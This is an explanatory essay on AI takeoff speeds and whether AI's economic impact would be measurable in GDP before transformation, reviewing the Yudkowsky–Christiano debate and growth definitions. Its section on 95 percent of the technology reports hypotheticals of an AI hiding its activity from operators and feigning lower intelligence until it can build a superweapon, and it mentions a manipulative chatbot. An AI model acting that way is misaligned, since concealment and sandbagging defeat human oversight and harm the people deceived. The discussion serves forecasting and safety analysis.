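# Would AI's economic effects be measurable before it transforms the economy?

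## What is the disagreement about, and what do the economic terms mean?

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, though exact definitions differ. People who expect it disagree about what the economy will look like in the years just before it arrives. Some expect a long period in which AI visibly raises growth, changes prices and attracts a growing share of spending. Others expect economic statistics to look ordinary until very late.

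GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of every country's GDP, and in recent decades it has mostly grown by 3 to 5% a year. In the first picture, that rate climbs through 10% and then 30% before anything decisive happens, so people live for some years in an unprecedented economy while AI is still short of its full strength. In the second picture, growth stays near its usual rate until an abrupt break. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known defender of the second picture, said in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online exchange, that growth "stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 ...". The other participant, Paul Christiano, helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback and defends the first picture. A third group doubts that anyone could tell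 the two apart from official figures, since much of what AI produces might have no price, or a misleading one.

The usual terms are slow takeoff, in which AI's impact grows from modest to overwhelming over years, with visible intermediate stages, and fast takeoff, in which this happens abruptly. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024) objects that readers take "slow" to mean a later date, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Christiano had already written that slow takeoff means a larger impact, sooner. Yudkowsky replied that this is true only if one counts back from superintelligence. If one counts forward from 2021, he said, people who believed in a slow takeoff usually expected the big effects later.

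### A two-good economy

Suppose an island produces only translated pages and haircuts. In year one the islanders buy 1,000 of each at $10 apiece. Each page and each haircut takes an hour of work, so the total is 2,000 hours. Here are four things that could happen in year two.

| | Pages | Price of a page | Haircuts | Price of a haircut | Nominal GDP | Real GDP (year-one prices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
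| Year one | 1,000 | $10 | 1,000 | $10 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Inflation | 1,000 | $11 | 1,000 | $11 | $22,000 | $20,000 |
| Relative price change | 1,000 | $8 | 1,000 | $12 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Reallocation | 1,200 | $10 | 800 | $10 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Real growth | 1,500 | $8 | 1,000 | $10 | $22,000 | $25,000 |

Nominal GDP adds up sales at current prices. Real GDP removes price changes so that quantities can be compared, and the last column does this by valuing everything at year-one prices. The deflator is the price index used to convert nominal GDP into real GDP. With inflation, a general rise in prices, the deflator rises to 1.10. Dividing $22,000 by 1.10 gives the original $20,000, because the islanders have spent more money on the same things.

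A relative price change is one good becoming more expensive or cheaper compared with others. For example, a translated page used to trade for one haircut and now trades for two thirds of one. That is a big change for translators, but measured inflation is zero because the old basket of goods still costs $20,000. In an example of reallocation, 200 hours of work move from hairdressing to translating, so some people change jobs, but total output stays the same. Both cases matter for AI because a technology could greatly change particular occupations while growth and inflation stay flat.

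In the last row, new software lets a translator finish one and a half pages an hour. Nominal GDP rises by 10% and real GDP by 25%, because the price of a page falls and sales figures therefore understate the gain in output. The 25% is calculated at year-one prices. At year-two prices, the goods of year one would have cost $18,000, and real growth is 22%. The choice of prices affects the growth figure whenever goods get cheaper at different rates.

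Productivity is output per hour worked. In the same row, it rises from $10 to $12.50. If the islanders have no use for another 500 pages, the translators can produce the usual 1,000 in 667 hours and go home, which leaves real GDP at $20,000 and raises productivity to about $12. Productivity can therefore rise without output rising if people take the gain as free time or lose their jobs. Economists also use total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, to avoid crediting a new technology with output that extra machines would have produced anyway.

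Then there is the software. Say the translators in the last row pay a local firm $2,000 a year for it. The software is an intermediate input, something a firm buys and uses up in production, and GDP does not count it separately, because the $12,000 that customers pay for pages already covers it. If the software firm doubles its fee and nothing else changes, its revenue doubles, the translators keep $2,000 less, and GDP stays exactly where it was. So the sales of AI companies are a poor guide to what AI adds to output. (A computer that lasts for years is a different matter. GDP treats it as investment, a final good, and counts it in the year of purchase.)

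### Capability, use and measurement

Much of the argument about AI and growth conflates three events that can be years apart. First, someone builds a system that can do a task. Then people and firms use it widely. Finally, its effects may appear in official statistics.

Cost, construction and the need for regulatory approval can delay the second event after the first. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, points out that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems and become cheap later, and that speeding up the whole world economy might require companies to design and test new products and build factories and chip plants to make them. Yudkowsky puts more weight on regulatory approval. In the 2021 exchange, he observed that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but then needed years to get permission to sell it,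 so cutting the design time to an hour would change nothing. He also imagined a company with technology good enough for a true self-driving car, in a scenario where the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved the car for sale.

Wide use of a technology may also have little effect on the accounts. In the comments on the exchange, Yudkowsky gave the example of machine translation, which Google offers without making much obvious profit. He noted that when several firms compete, they may earn far less than the value they produce, and their earnings may hardly change as the product improves.

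GDP can also rise before AI does any useful work. Christiano expected companies to put trillions of dollars into AI, largely in hopes of future profit, and the buildings and chips that money buys count toward GDP as investment. A rise in output during a construction boom would therefore be real, but it would not show that AI had made anyone more productive.

In late 2026 the best AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. More than a billion people use AI. The first two events have therefore happened, at least in part, but whether AI has changed the output and productivity figures is a separate question.

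### From 2008 to 2021

The argument started in late 2008 on a blog, where Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself so fast that a single project would outrun the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for this rapid self-improvement. Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take for an investor to believe in such a plan.

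The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's project. In 1962 Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones, and in 1968 he gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse. The project was close to an ideal UberTool, but it displaced nobody, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. On 18 November he put the chance that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. He thought Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10%.

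Yudkowsky's case rested on feedback. A fixed investment that pays out at a steady rate m gives a total return of y = mt after time t. If the investor reinvests the returns, then dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially. An AI that rewrites its own thinking is reinvesting in the same way. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that such a loop should either peter out or explode, because only a finely tuned law of diminishing returns would produce gradual growth. One commenter objected that the equation doesn't imply this, since m can take any value and growth can be slow or fast accordingly. The commenter is right about the equation, but Yudkowsky was using it as an illustration, and he said in the same post that he did not believe anyone could predict the course of a takeoff mathematically.

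Economic growth came into the 2008 debate mainly as evidence. Hanson used earlier jumps in the growth rate, such as those from farming and industry, to estimate the size of the next one. Yudkowsky thought it absurd to forecast a one-month doubling time for the economy without knowing what the next big invention was. He allowed that a series of drugs that each raised IQ by five points might bring the doubling time to about seven years, but he saw no reason for it to stop falling at a month if the invention was a self-improving AI.

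Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) framed AI takeoff as a question about economic growth. It calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2022) puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought somewhat weaker AI would come first and would already be very valuable, but Alexander reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

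A statistician could in principle check whether the test had been met. But Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, argued in December 2020 that it measures the wrong thing. He said people who worry about AI should instead try to estimate the date of the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks. He thought there was a good chance that this point would come years before growth sped up, though it could also come years after. That uncertainty was enough for his argument, because it means GDP is only loosely related to the point of no return. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano heard the argument and still expected growth to speed up first.

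Yudkowsky and Christiano then discussed the 2018 essay directly, in September 2021, and spent much of the conversation looking for something to bet on. On the economy, they came closest when Christiano suggested a year of 10% world growth "before doom", which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic year, but he conceded that if growth reached 10% clearly because AI had spread everywhere, that would sound much more like Christiano's story than his own. Christiano had no matching concession to make, because Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth right up to the end, and growth would also be ordinary if AI turned out not to matter much. Years of ordinary growth are therefore some evidence against Christiano's view but little evidence for Yudkowsky's. Some months later they settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasters on the site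 Metaculus put the four-year test at 69% when Alexander wrote, about four points lower than before the debate.

Later work has blurred the line between the camps. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) models a takeoff that is continuous but still very fast. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Davidson gives even odds that AI will take less than three years to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, presumably weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them, and a 10% chance that it will take less than three months. One reason is that he expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. His estimates are about what AI could readily do. Actual use would lag behind that, and published figures would lag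 further.

### Why it matters

If AI's effects build up visibly over years, there is time to prepare. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level and see how they behave, and governments can come to recognize the problem while it is still manageable. If there is no such period, Alexander writes, conventional wisdom will still hold that transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives, and the safety work will have to be finished beforehand, without trial and error. Someone who expects a slow takeoff therefore has reason to put less effort now into getting every technical detail right in advance and more into building the capacity to steer governments and companies. A slow takeoff would still be difficult, because many firms and states would be shaping the outcome at once and none would control it.

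All this assumes that people who see the effects will act on them. In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted this, citing Covid, a slow and fairly predictable emergency in which rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own supply. Kokotajlo's doubt is different. He lists the hoped-for benefits of a slow takeoff, including small failures to learn from and widespread alarm while there is still time, and thinks profitable products and visible research progress could provide much of this while world output was still growing at 3%.

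## What should count as an economic impact of AI?

Definitions of AI's economic impact differ in whether they concern what AI could do or what it has done, and in whether they concern the level of output or its growth rate. A world with profitable AI products, worried voters and 3% growth would therefore be heavily affected by AI under some definitions and almost unaffected under others. People using different definitions could also disagree about when the impact began, even if they agreed on every event of the next ten years.

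### Growth thresholds

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* calls this the standard definition. Cotra explained the choice of ten in a 2022 Future of Life Institute interview, *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Growth rose about tenfold with the Industrial Revolution, from roughly 0.1% a year to roughly 1%. The same increase today would raise growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%.

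The assumption about use means that this definition concerns potential growth, not actual growth. Cotra noted that developers might use their systems for military advantage instead of selling them, and then nobody would see the growth. Transformative AI in this sense could exist in a year when world output grows by 3%. The definition suits people who worry about what the systems can do, but no statistical office can check whether it has been met, because that requires estimating the growth that would have followed from uses that never happened. The definition is also unclear about regulation. If no government allows a self-driving car on the road, the car earns nothing, so on a strict reading it has no profitable use. But Cotra spoke of selling the systems in a free market, which suggests that she would ignore such bans.

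The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) from Stanford includes Holden Karnofsky's definition, which covers AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, but much faster. It uses no numerical threshold.

Explosive growth describes growth that has actually occurred. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year, which doubles output in under three years. He also paraphrases Cotra's definition of transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to 20 to 30% a year. His paraphrase omits her assumption about how the AI is used, which turns a claim about potential growth into one about actual growth.

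In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) state the 30% threshold more carefully, requiring real gross world product to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. If a war cuts output from 100 to 70 and peace brings it back to 95, growth in the recovery year is 36%, but the year does not count because output is still below its earlier peak. They also require the figures to come from statistical agencies working in conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies, so gains that such agencies would miss don't count either.

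Christiano's marker of 10% growth in a year is easier to reach. In the Yudkowsky and Christiano exchange, he put recent growth at 3 to 4% a year, and the highest figure he found was about 5.5%, for 2006–2007. A rule like Erdil and Besiroglu's would not exclude the kind of pandemic rebound that worried Yudkowsky. His example was a year of 10% growth after a year of none, which takes output from 100 to 100 to 110, a new peak. Averaging growth over the two years would exclude it, because the average is just under 5% a year.

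Yudkowsky also wanted the growth to come clearly from AI. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* proposes crediting AI with the vast majority of any acceleration in growth that has no other compelling cause. This rule is reasonable at 30% growth, since Davidson can name only a handful of other possible causes, such as radical biotechnology. It is much weaker at 6%, because a recovery, a construction boom and useful AI could each explain part of the increase.

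The most demanding threshold is the first year in which world output doubles. Kokotajlo thought Cotra's definition was much better, which fits his view that the chance to reduce the risks could be gone years before then.

All these thresholds apply to the world as a whole. GDP per head in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and world output has grown somewhat faster because the population has grown and poorer countries have been catching up. A single country can grow much faster by catching up with the leaders. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, mentions several East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year for long stretches, so 10% growth in one country may have nothing to do with AI. World figures, on the other hand, can hide very fast growth in one country. If a country that produces a quarter of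 world output grows by 30% while everyone else grows by the usual 3%, world output grows by 9.75%, just short of Christiano's marker.

### The four-year test and its precedents

The four-year test compares growth at two times. Christiano added that there should also be an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. Davidson expresses this comparison as a ratio, dividing each doubling time by the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. He reports that Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2, and put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

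Since the test depends on ratios, it can also be applied to the distant past. For AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a research group took estimates of world output from Wikipedia, most of them by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For every doubling in n years, they checked whether output had already doubled in 4n years or less before that doubling began. They found two apparent exceptions, both ancient:

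- World output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years.
- It doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, and had probably never doubled in 24,000 years before that. The records are sparse, but at the pace of growth just before this period a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

There was also a near miss, in which output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled in the 1,200 years before. The case does not technically qualify because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery.

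In Davidson's figures, the doubling time was 539 years in 1500, 223 in 1820, 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913. Each is between a third and a half as long as the one before, so even the Industrial Revolution, which Cotra used as her yardstick, was not a fast takeoff by this test. Since 1913, every doubling time has been more than half as long as the one before. The start of farming is the only transition that may have been a fast takeoff, but output figures for that period are little better than guesses, and "fast" then meant a thousand years. The record is a reason to expect a slower doubling first, but a weak one, because farming is also one of the two transitions that people most often compare with AI.

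The test can also yield "fast" when the technology improves gradually. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI may have no major effect on the whole economy until it is close to transformative, because even very rapid growth in a tiny sector barely changes total output.

### What is in the basket?

A more basic objection is that "world output" depends on which goods are in the basket and how much each one counts. Suppose a basket costs $100, with half spent on goods that AI makes far cheaper and half on goods that AI barely affects, whose prices fall by 10%. If the first half becomes 10 times cheaper, the basket costs $5 plus $45, or $50, and the same money buys 2 times as much as before. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $45, and the same money buys 2.2 times as much. Making half the basket another thousand times cheaper raises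 the measured total by only about 11%. If Christiano uses output to show how strange the world has become, this is a serious weakness.

Statistical agencies avoid a fixed basket by updating the weights as spending changes. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026), consumption growth is the sum of each good's growth rate multiplied by its share of total spending. If a good accounts for 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to consumption growth. Updating the weights does not remove the problem, because people may spend a smaller share of their money on whatever becomes abundant, and its growth then counts for less.

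Trammell's 2025 essay gives an extreme example. An economy has one good, whose output grows by 2% a year. Then a breakthrough automates its production and makes a second good possible. For 14 years productivity grows by 30% a year, and people put all the extra capacity into the second good, until they spend 66 of every 67 dollars on it. After that, output of the first good doubles every year, but productivity in the second stops improving. Because the first good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, GDP growth is 100% divided by 67, or 1.5%, which is lower than before the breakthrough, although everyone is far better off. If the second good had never existed, measured growth would have been 100%.

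The example depends on the tastes Trammell assumes and on the second good's sudden stagnation. He uses it to show what is possible, and he still thinks it much more likely than not that advanced enough AI would eventually push world growth above 10%. He also doesn't think that valuing everything at old prices would help. If someone found a way to make caviar very cheaply and also built a car that runs on caviar, GDP at the old caviar price might grow enormously without the world looking very different. The basket matters most when relative prices change dramatically, so it is a bigger problem for the four-year test and the one-year doubling than for a rise in growth from 3% to 5%.

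### Counting tasks

Davidson reports GDP figures but relies mainly on the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" perform. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so it includes a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak. Davidson weights each task by the total amount people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if the necessary engineering and reorganisation would be profitable and organisations could finish it within a year by making it a priority.

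The summary of his work from Open Philanthropy distinguishes between performing tasks and automating them. AI that can perform a task could readily automate it only if there is also enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, for example, all the copies of an excellent email-writing system must together write more than a billion a day.

Davidson's measure of takeoff runs from 20% of these tasks to all of them, and he admits that the starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as driving, could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% the effects might already be transformative. He also acknowledges that the share is hard to observe, that new tasks keep appearing that are not on the 2020 list, and that the measure leaves out the cost of running the AI. The share of tasks that AI actually does would have to be measured separately.

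World output was about $100 trillion and workers received about half of it, so the 20% mark represents work worth about $10 trillion a year, or 10% of output. A 10% gain in output leaves the world equally rich in the end whether it arrives over ten years or in one, but the effect on annual growth is very different. Spread over ten years, the gain adds about one percentage point a year, which raises growth from 3% to 4% and passes none of the thresholds above. If the whole gain comes in one year, growth jumps to 13%, passes Christiano's marker, and then returns to 3%.

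### Revenue and value

One way to measure AI's impact is by AI companies' sales, since companies report them. Davidson similarly took estimates of $10 billion to $100 billion for the size of the AI market as a sign that AI could then automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. He allowed that AI's effect on GDP might be larger than the market.

Competing sellers may earn far less than the value they produce. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky gave this as a reason to be wary of a bet on income from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Christiano would have won if that income grew along a smooth exponential, and Yudkowsky if it was jumpier. Suppose a program saves a law firm $10,000 a year and costs its maker $500 to run. A single seller could charge almost $10,000. If several sellers offer equally good programs, they undercut one another until the price is close to $500, and the firm keeps about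 $9,500 of the benefit. If all the programs then improve and save the firm $20,000 at the same running cost, the price is still about $500. A big jump in what AI can do might therefore not change the sellers' revenue.

Revenue can also exceed the value created. Yudkowsky imagined a chatbot that persuades hundreds of millions of susceptible people to give away much of their income. He did not expect this to happen, but such a system could make trillions of dollars while leaving its users worse off.

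Counting the quantity of AI instead of its revenue doesn't measure the benefit to buyers either. According to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), spending on AI is rising quickly, but the quantity of AI, adjusted for quality, is rising by more than 2,000% a year. A firm that gets twenty times as much AI for its money gains a lot if it has work for the extra AI to do, but very little if it doesn't.

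### Kokotajlo's five conditions

Kokotajlo proposed defining slow takeoff without any reference to output. His definition applies to what he calls the crucial period, the time leading up to the first major potential point of no return. The takeoff is slower the more fully these five conditions hold during that period:

- There are warning shots, meaning smaller AI failures that people can learn from before a catastrophic one.
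- The most important AI systems are diverse, and are not all versions of the same model.
- Many more people are aware of the risks and very worried about them.
- Many competing projects are making progress in AI, and no small group of them is far ahead.
- The world is already changing strangely, with important events happening fast and new technologies upsetting people's expectations.

He conceded that these conditions give no precise way to settle a bet. He preferred to start from a vague definition of the right thing and sharpen it. He expected some correlation between these conditions and the four-year test, though probably not a very strong one.

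The definition is also hard to apply during the crucial period, because that period ends at a point of no return that people may not recognise when it comes. Someone living through it could see warning shots and public alarm but could not know how much of the period was left. The conditions can conflict too, for example if dozens of competing projects all build on the same model. They are more useful as a list of things to watch than as a pass-or-fail test for a takeoff.

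### One path under every definition

On the following imaginary path, world output starts at $100 trillion and a pandemic reduces it in year 1.

| Year | World output ($tr) | Growth | Tasks AI could readily automate | Tasks AI actually does | AI companies' revenue ($tr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0 | −6% | 10% | 2% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 104.3 | 11% | 25% | 4% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 108.5 | 4% | 60% | 8% | 0.9 |
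| 4 | 121.5 | 12% | 90% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 164.1 | 35% | 100% | 45% | 1.0 |

Suppose also that the AI available in year 3 was the first that would have raised growth to 30% if people had used it everywhere it was profitable. The definitions then give these answers.

| Definition | When the path meets it |
|---|---|
| AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | Year 2 |
| 10% world growth in a year, from any cause | Year 2 |
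| Cotra's tenfold acceleration, assuming use wherever profitable | Year 3 |
| 10% world growth in a year, leaving out recoveries | Year 4 |
| AI actually does 20% of cognitive tasks | Year 4 |
| AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | Year 5 |
| Explosive growth (output above 130% of its previous peak) | Year 5 |
| World output doubles in one year | Not by year 5 |
| Four-year test | Undecided |

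The 11% growth in year 2 is mostly recovery, since output is only about 4% above its pre-pandemic level. Davidson's main measure, the time from 20% to 100% of tasks, gives a takeoff of about three years. His growth measure, the time from 5% to 20% a year excluding recoveries, gives about one year, because people were slow to put the AI to work and then did so all at once. World output rose by more than $40 trillion in year 5, though someone who followed only AI companies' revenue would have thought the boom ended in year 4.

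The result of the four-year test depends on year 6. If output doubles in that year, the first one-year doubling has come before any four-year doubling, and the takeoff was fast. If output grows by another 35% instead, it reaches $221 trillion, more than twice the figure for year 2. That is a complete four-year doubling, so the takeoff was slow. The first five years are identical in both cases, so nobody could have known during them which kind of takeoff it was.

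The table lacks the facts needed to apply Kokotajlo's conditions. Suppose an AI system causes a long blackout in year 2 that frightens the public, two companies do nearly all the important research using versions of one model, and the point of no return comes at the end of year 3. The takeoff is then slow in terms of warning shots and risk awareness, but fast in terms of diversity and competition. Apart from the rebound, growth has not yet risen above 4% by the point of no return.

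## Would less capable AI already be worth a great deal?

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks weaker AI will come first and will already be worth a great deal. The transcript of Yudkowsky and Christiano opens with Yudkowsky's reply to "Takeoff Speeds", almost passage by passage, and continues with their argument about it. Christiano's case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers try to make AI as useful as they can, so if some feature would make it much more useful, they add it early.
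2. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, someone can build a slightly worse one.
3. The slightly worse system would be nearly as valuable. It would raise growth almost as fast and give almost as great a military advantage.
4. Investors see this coming and spend heavily, so someone builds the weaker system as soon as it would pay.
5. Therefore AI has large economic effects before it has decisive ones.

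Christiano imagined a company that can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argued that six months earlier, someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise half as much and train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because that would have brought six months of enormous profits. Most technologies seem to have useful precursors. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists chess programs, computers and ships among the examples of gradual progress that support Christiano's view. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

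"Before" in the premises could mean five years or five days, but the four-year test requires it to mean years. Christiano argues for the timescale separately.

### When AI overtakes people

Christiano expects AI to become gradually more useful in any given field until it contributes as much as the people working there. The effect after that depends on how long AI's contribution takes to double. In the table below, people's contribution stays at 100 and AI's doubles every year.

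| Year | People | AI | Total | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 100 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 6% |
| −2 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 11% |
| −1 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 67% |

Growth speeds up a lot around the crossover, but the speedup takes years. It would take weeks if AI's contribution doubled every week. Christiano put the doubling time at about a year because he expected AI to be improving at roughly its current pace when it reached the crossover, unless research spending was rising much faster by then.

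He applied the same reasoning to AI research, asking why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its own ability in ten seconds, and not much earlier, when doubling took a year. If the decisive system can overtake everyone in a day, an earlier system that needed a month would already have done so.

This argument makes a takeoff of a few days less likely, but it does not show that takeoff would last as long as four years. In the exchange, Christiano spoke of doubling times that fall from 12 months to 6 and then to 3. If they kept halving, the total (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on) would never exceed 24 months. Some physical limit would interrupt the series, but an acceleration that starts with a one-year doubling could still be over within two years. World output would have to be growing quickly before that acceleration began to complete a four-year doubling in time.

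The argument also assumes that people use AI in research as soon as it helps. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI sped up everything except the journal editors. Christiano said he meant the overall speed of research, with whatever bottlenecks exist in practice. He would have been wrong, he said, if a human gatekeeper kept that speed from ever doubling. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing.

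Yudkowsky did not accept that "as fast as the humans" had a clear meaning. He asked what the vertical axis would be on a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a fixed task, or the revenue from a fixed amount of research. Yudkowsky said the first would be cool to measure but was not obviously relevant to anything important.

### Ninety-five percent of the technology

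Yudkowsky mainly disputes premise 3, that a slightly worse system is nearly as valuable. He agrees that every invention has precursors, but argues that a design with 19 of the 20 key ideas need not perform 95% as well, or have even 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none flew at a fifth of its speed. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human brain technology, yet they have far less than 10% of our impact on the world.

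Some of these examples are stronger than others. Bitcoin's success depended partly on everyone choosing the same currency, so a slightly worse rival could fail even if its technology was nearly as good. The Flyer is a better example because flight has a physical threshold. The chimpanzee example is the most relevant because it involves a change in intelligence. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest invention, which is all that premise 3 requires.

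Christiano answered the chimpanzee example with premise 1. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction in their own surroundings, not for doing science, so a small change could make their descendants vastly better at science. Alexander compares this to a company that designs ever better products but has no sales department. When the chief executive opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the company had neglected sales for years. AI developers are unlikely to neglect usefulness in the same way.

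Christiano also argued that the example is only limited evidence for the sudden view. Suppose someone thinks evolution had a one-in-three chance of producing a jump even if progress in intelligence is naturally gradual, because it was selecting for something else. The jump can then at most triple the odds in favour of the sudden view, raising a 25% probability to no more than 50%. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away an awkward fact often deserve a low probability to begin with. If the chance of a jump was one in ten instead, the same person could end up at 77%.

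Yudkowsky conceded that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers are aiming for general ability. But he thought the human case also shows which designs are possible, since brains that evolved to chip flint and outwit other humans turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering. Christiano's forecast requires AI general enough to double the world economy in four years, and requires that nobody find the more general kind during those years. Yudkowsky thought Christiano had given no concrete picture of such an AI.

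Gradual progress between chimpanzees and humans would not necessarily support Christiano's view either. Alexander scaled the 500 million years of evolution since the Cambrian period to the history of AI since 1955, which makes the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans equal to about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so going from that level to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff. Alexander called the comparison "very very unlikely and forced", and Christiano persuaded him not to give the chimpanzee example much weight.

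The effect of a system can also jump because of its circumstances. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants to act against its operators. It does nothing while it can hide only 95% of its activity, because it doesn't want to get caught, but it acts once it is sure it can hide everything. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ is 200, doubles every six months, and must reach 800 before it can build a superweapon. Its best plan is to pretend to be less intelligent for a year. Economic growth would stay below what the AI's real ability could support, and then the AI's effect would jump suddenly. Premise 3 fails here because the weaker system never delivers its value, and slow regulation could have the same effect.

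### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split k other atoms on average. After 10,000 rounds, the reaction shrinks to about one 22,000th of its original size if k is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. An AI just below a similar threshold would run out of improvements to itself after a few, while one just above it would keep improving. Two nearly identical systems would then have very different effects, so premise 3 would again fail.

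Christiano replied that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at doing so, and that it will speed up research slightly before it does so radically. Yudkowsky did not dispute the order, but said the mediocre stage might come a month or an hour before the great one. People went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI over the last 10,000 years, which is a very short time on the timescale of evolution.

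But crossing a threshold doesn't guarantee fast growth. With k at 1.001, a reaction takes 693 rounds to double. Each round takes a tiny fraction of a second in a nuclear pile, but in AI research a round might be a training run lasting months. Even at one round a week, doubling would take 13 years. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also requires that rounds be short, or that k climb quickly once it passes 1.

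He expects this because the owners of a working AI could make it 100 times larger by using 100 times as many chips, and it could run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a brain. In an earlier paper he noted that engineers took about 18 months to double the number of transistors on a chip, and that minds running a million times as fast could do that much thinking in 47 seconds. Alexander points out that inputs other than thinking would then limit the speed of progress.

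Alexander was not convinced by the analogy. He imagined that Elon Musk became immortal and replaced his brain with an editable computer of equal ability. Musk would already be above the threshold, because he would eventually find a way to make himself smarter, and then another, but the first step might take years. Alexander also saw no sign of a gap between AI that helps a little with research and AI that does all of it. He expected that in some laboratories interns do much of the work and a brilliant professor solves the problems they can't, so there is a level of ability that is enough for two thirds of the job. He thought a sudden jump after a long period of gradual progress was possible, but that the claim needed positive evidence.

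### A prototype outside the main field

Even if AI companies sell better and better products, the decisive system could be an odd prototype that few people were funding. Yudkowsky thinks someone might spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He noted that the Wright Flyer and the first atomic pile were small projects compared with what people were then spending on travelling machines and military research. His example from AI is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go. Many companies were investing billions in better software at the time, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's hardware was trying to build that system.

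This objection is to premise 4, that investors notice and fund the weaker versions. Yudkowsky used the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for discoverable things that few people know. He argued that Christiano's forecast requires that there be no such secrets about the path to powerful AI. A trillion dollars could go into AI research, and the decisive system could still come from outside that research.

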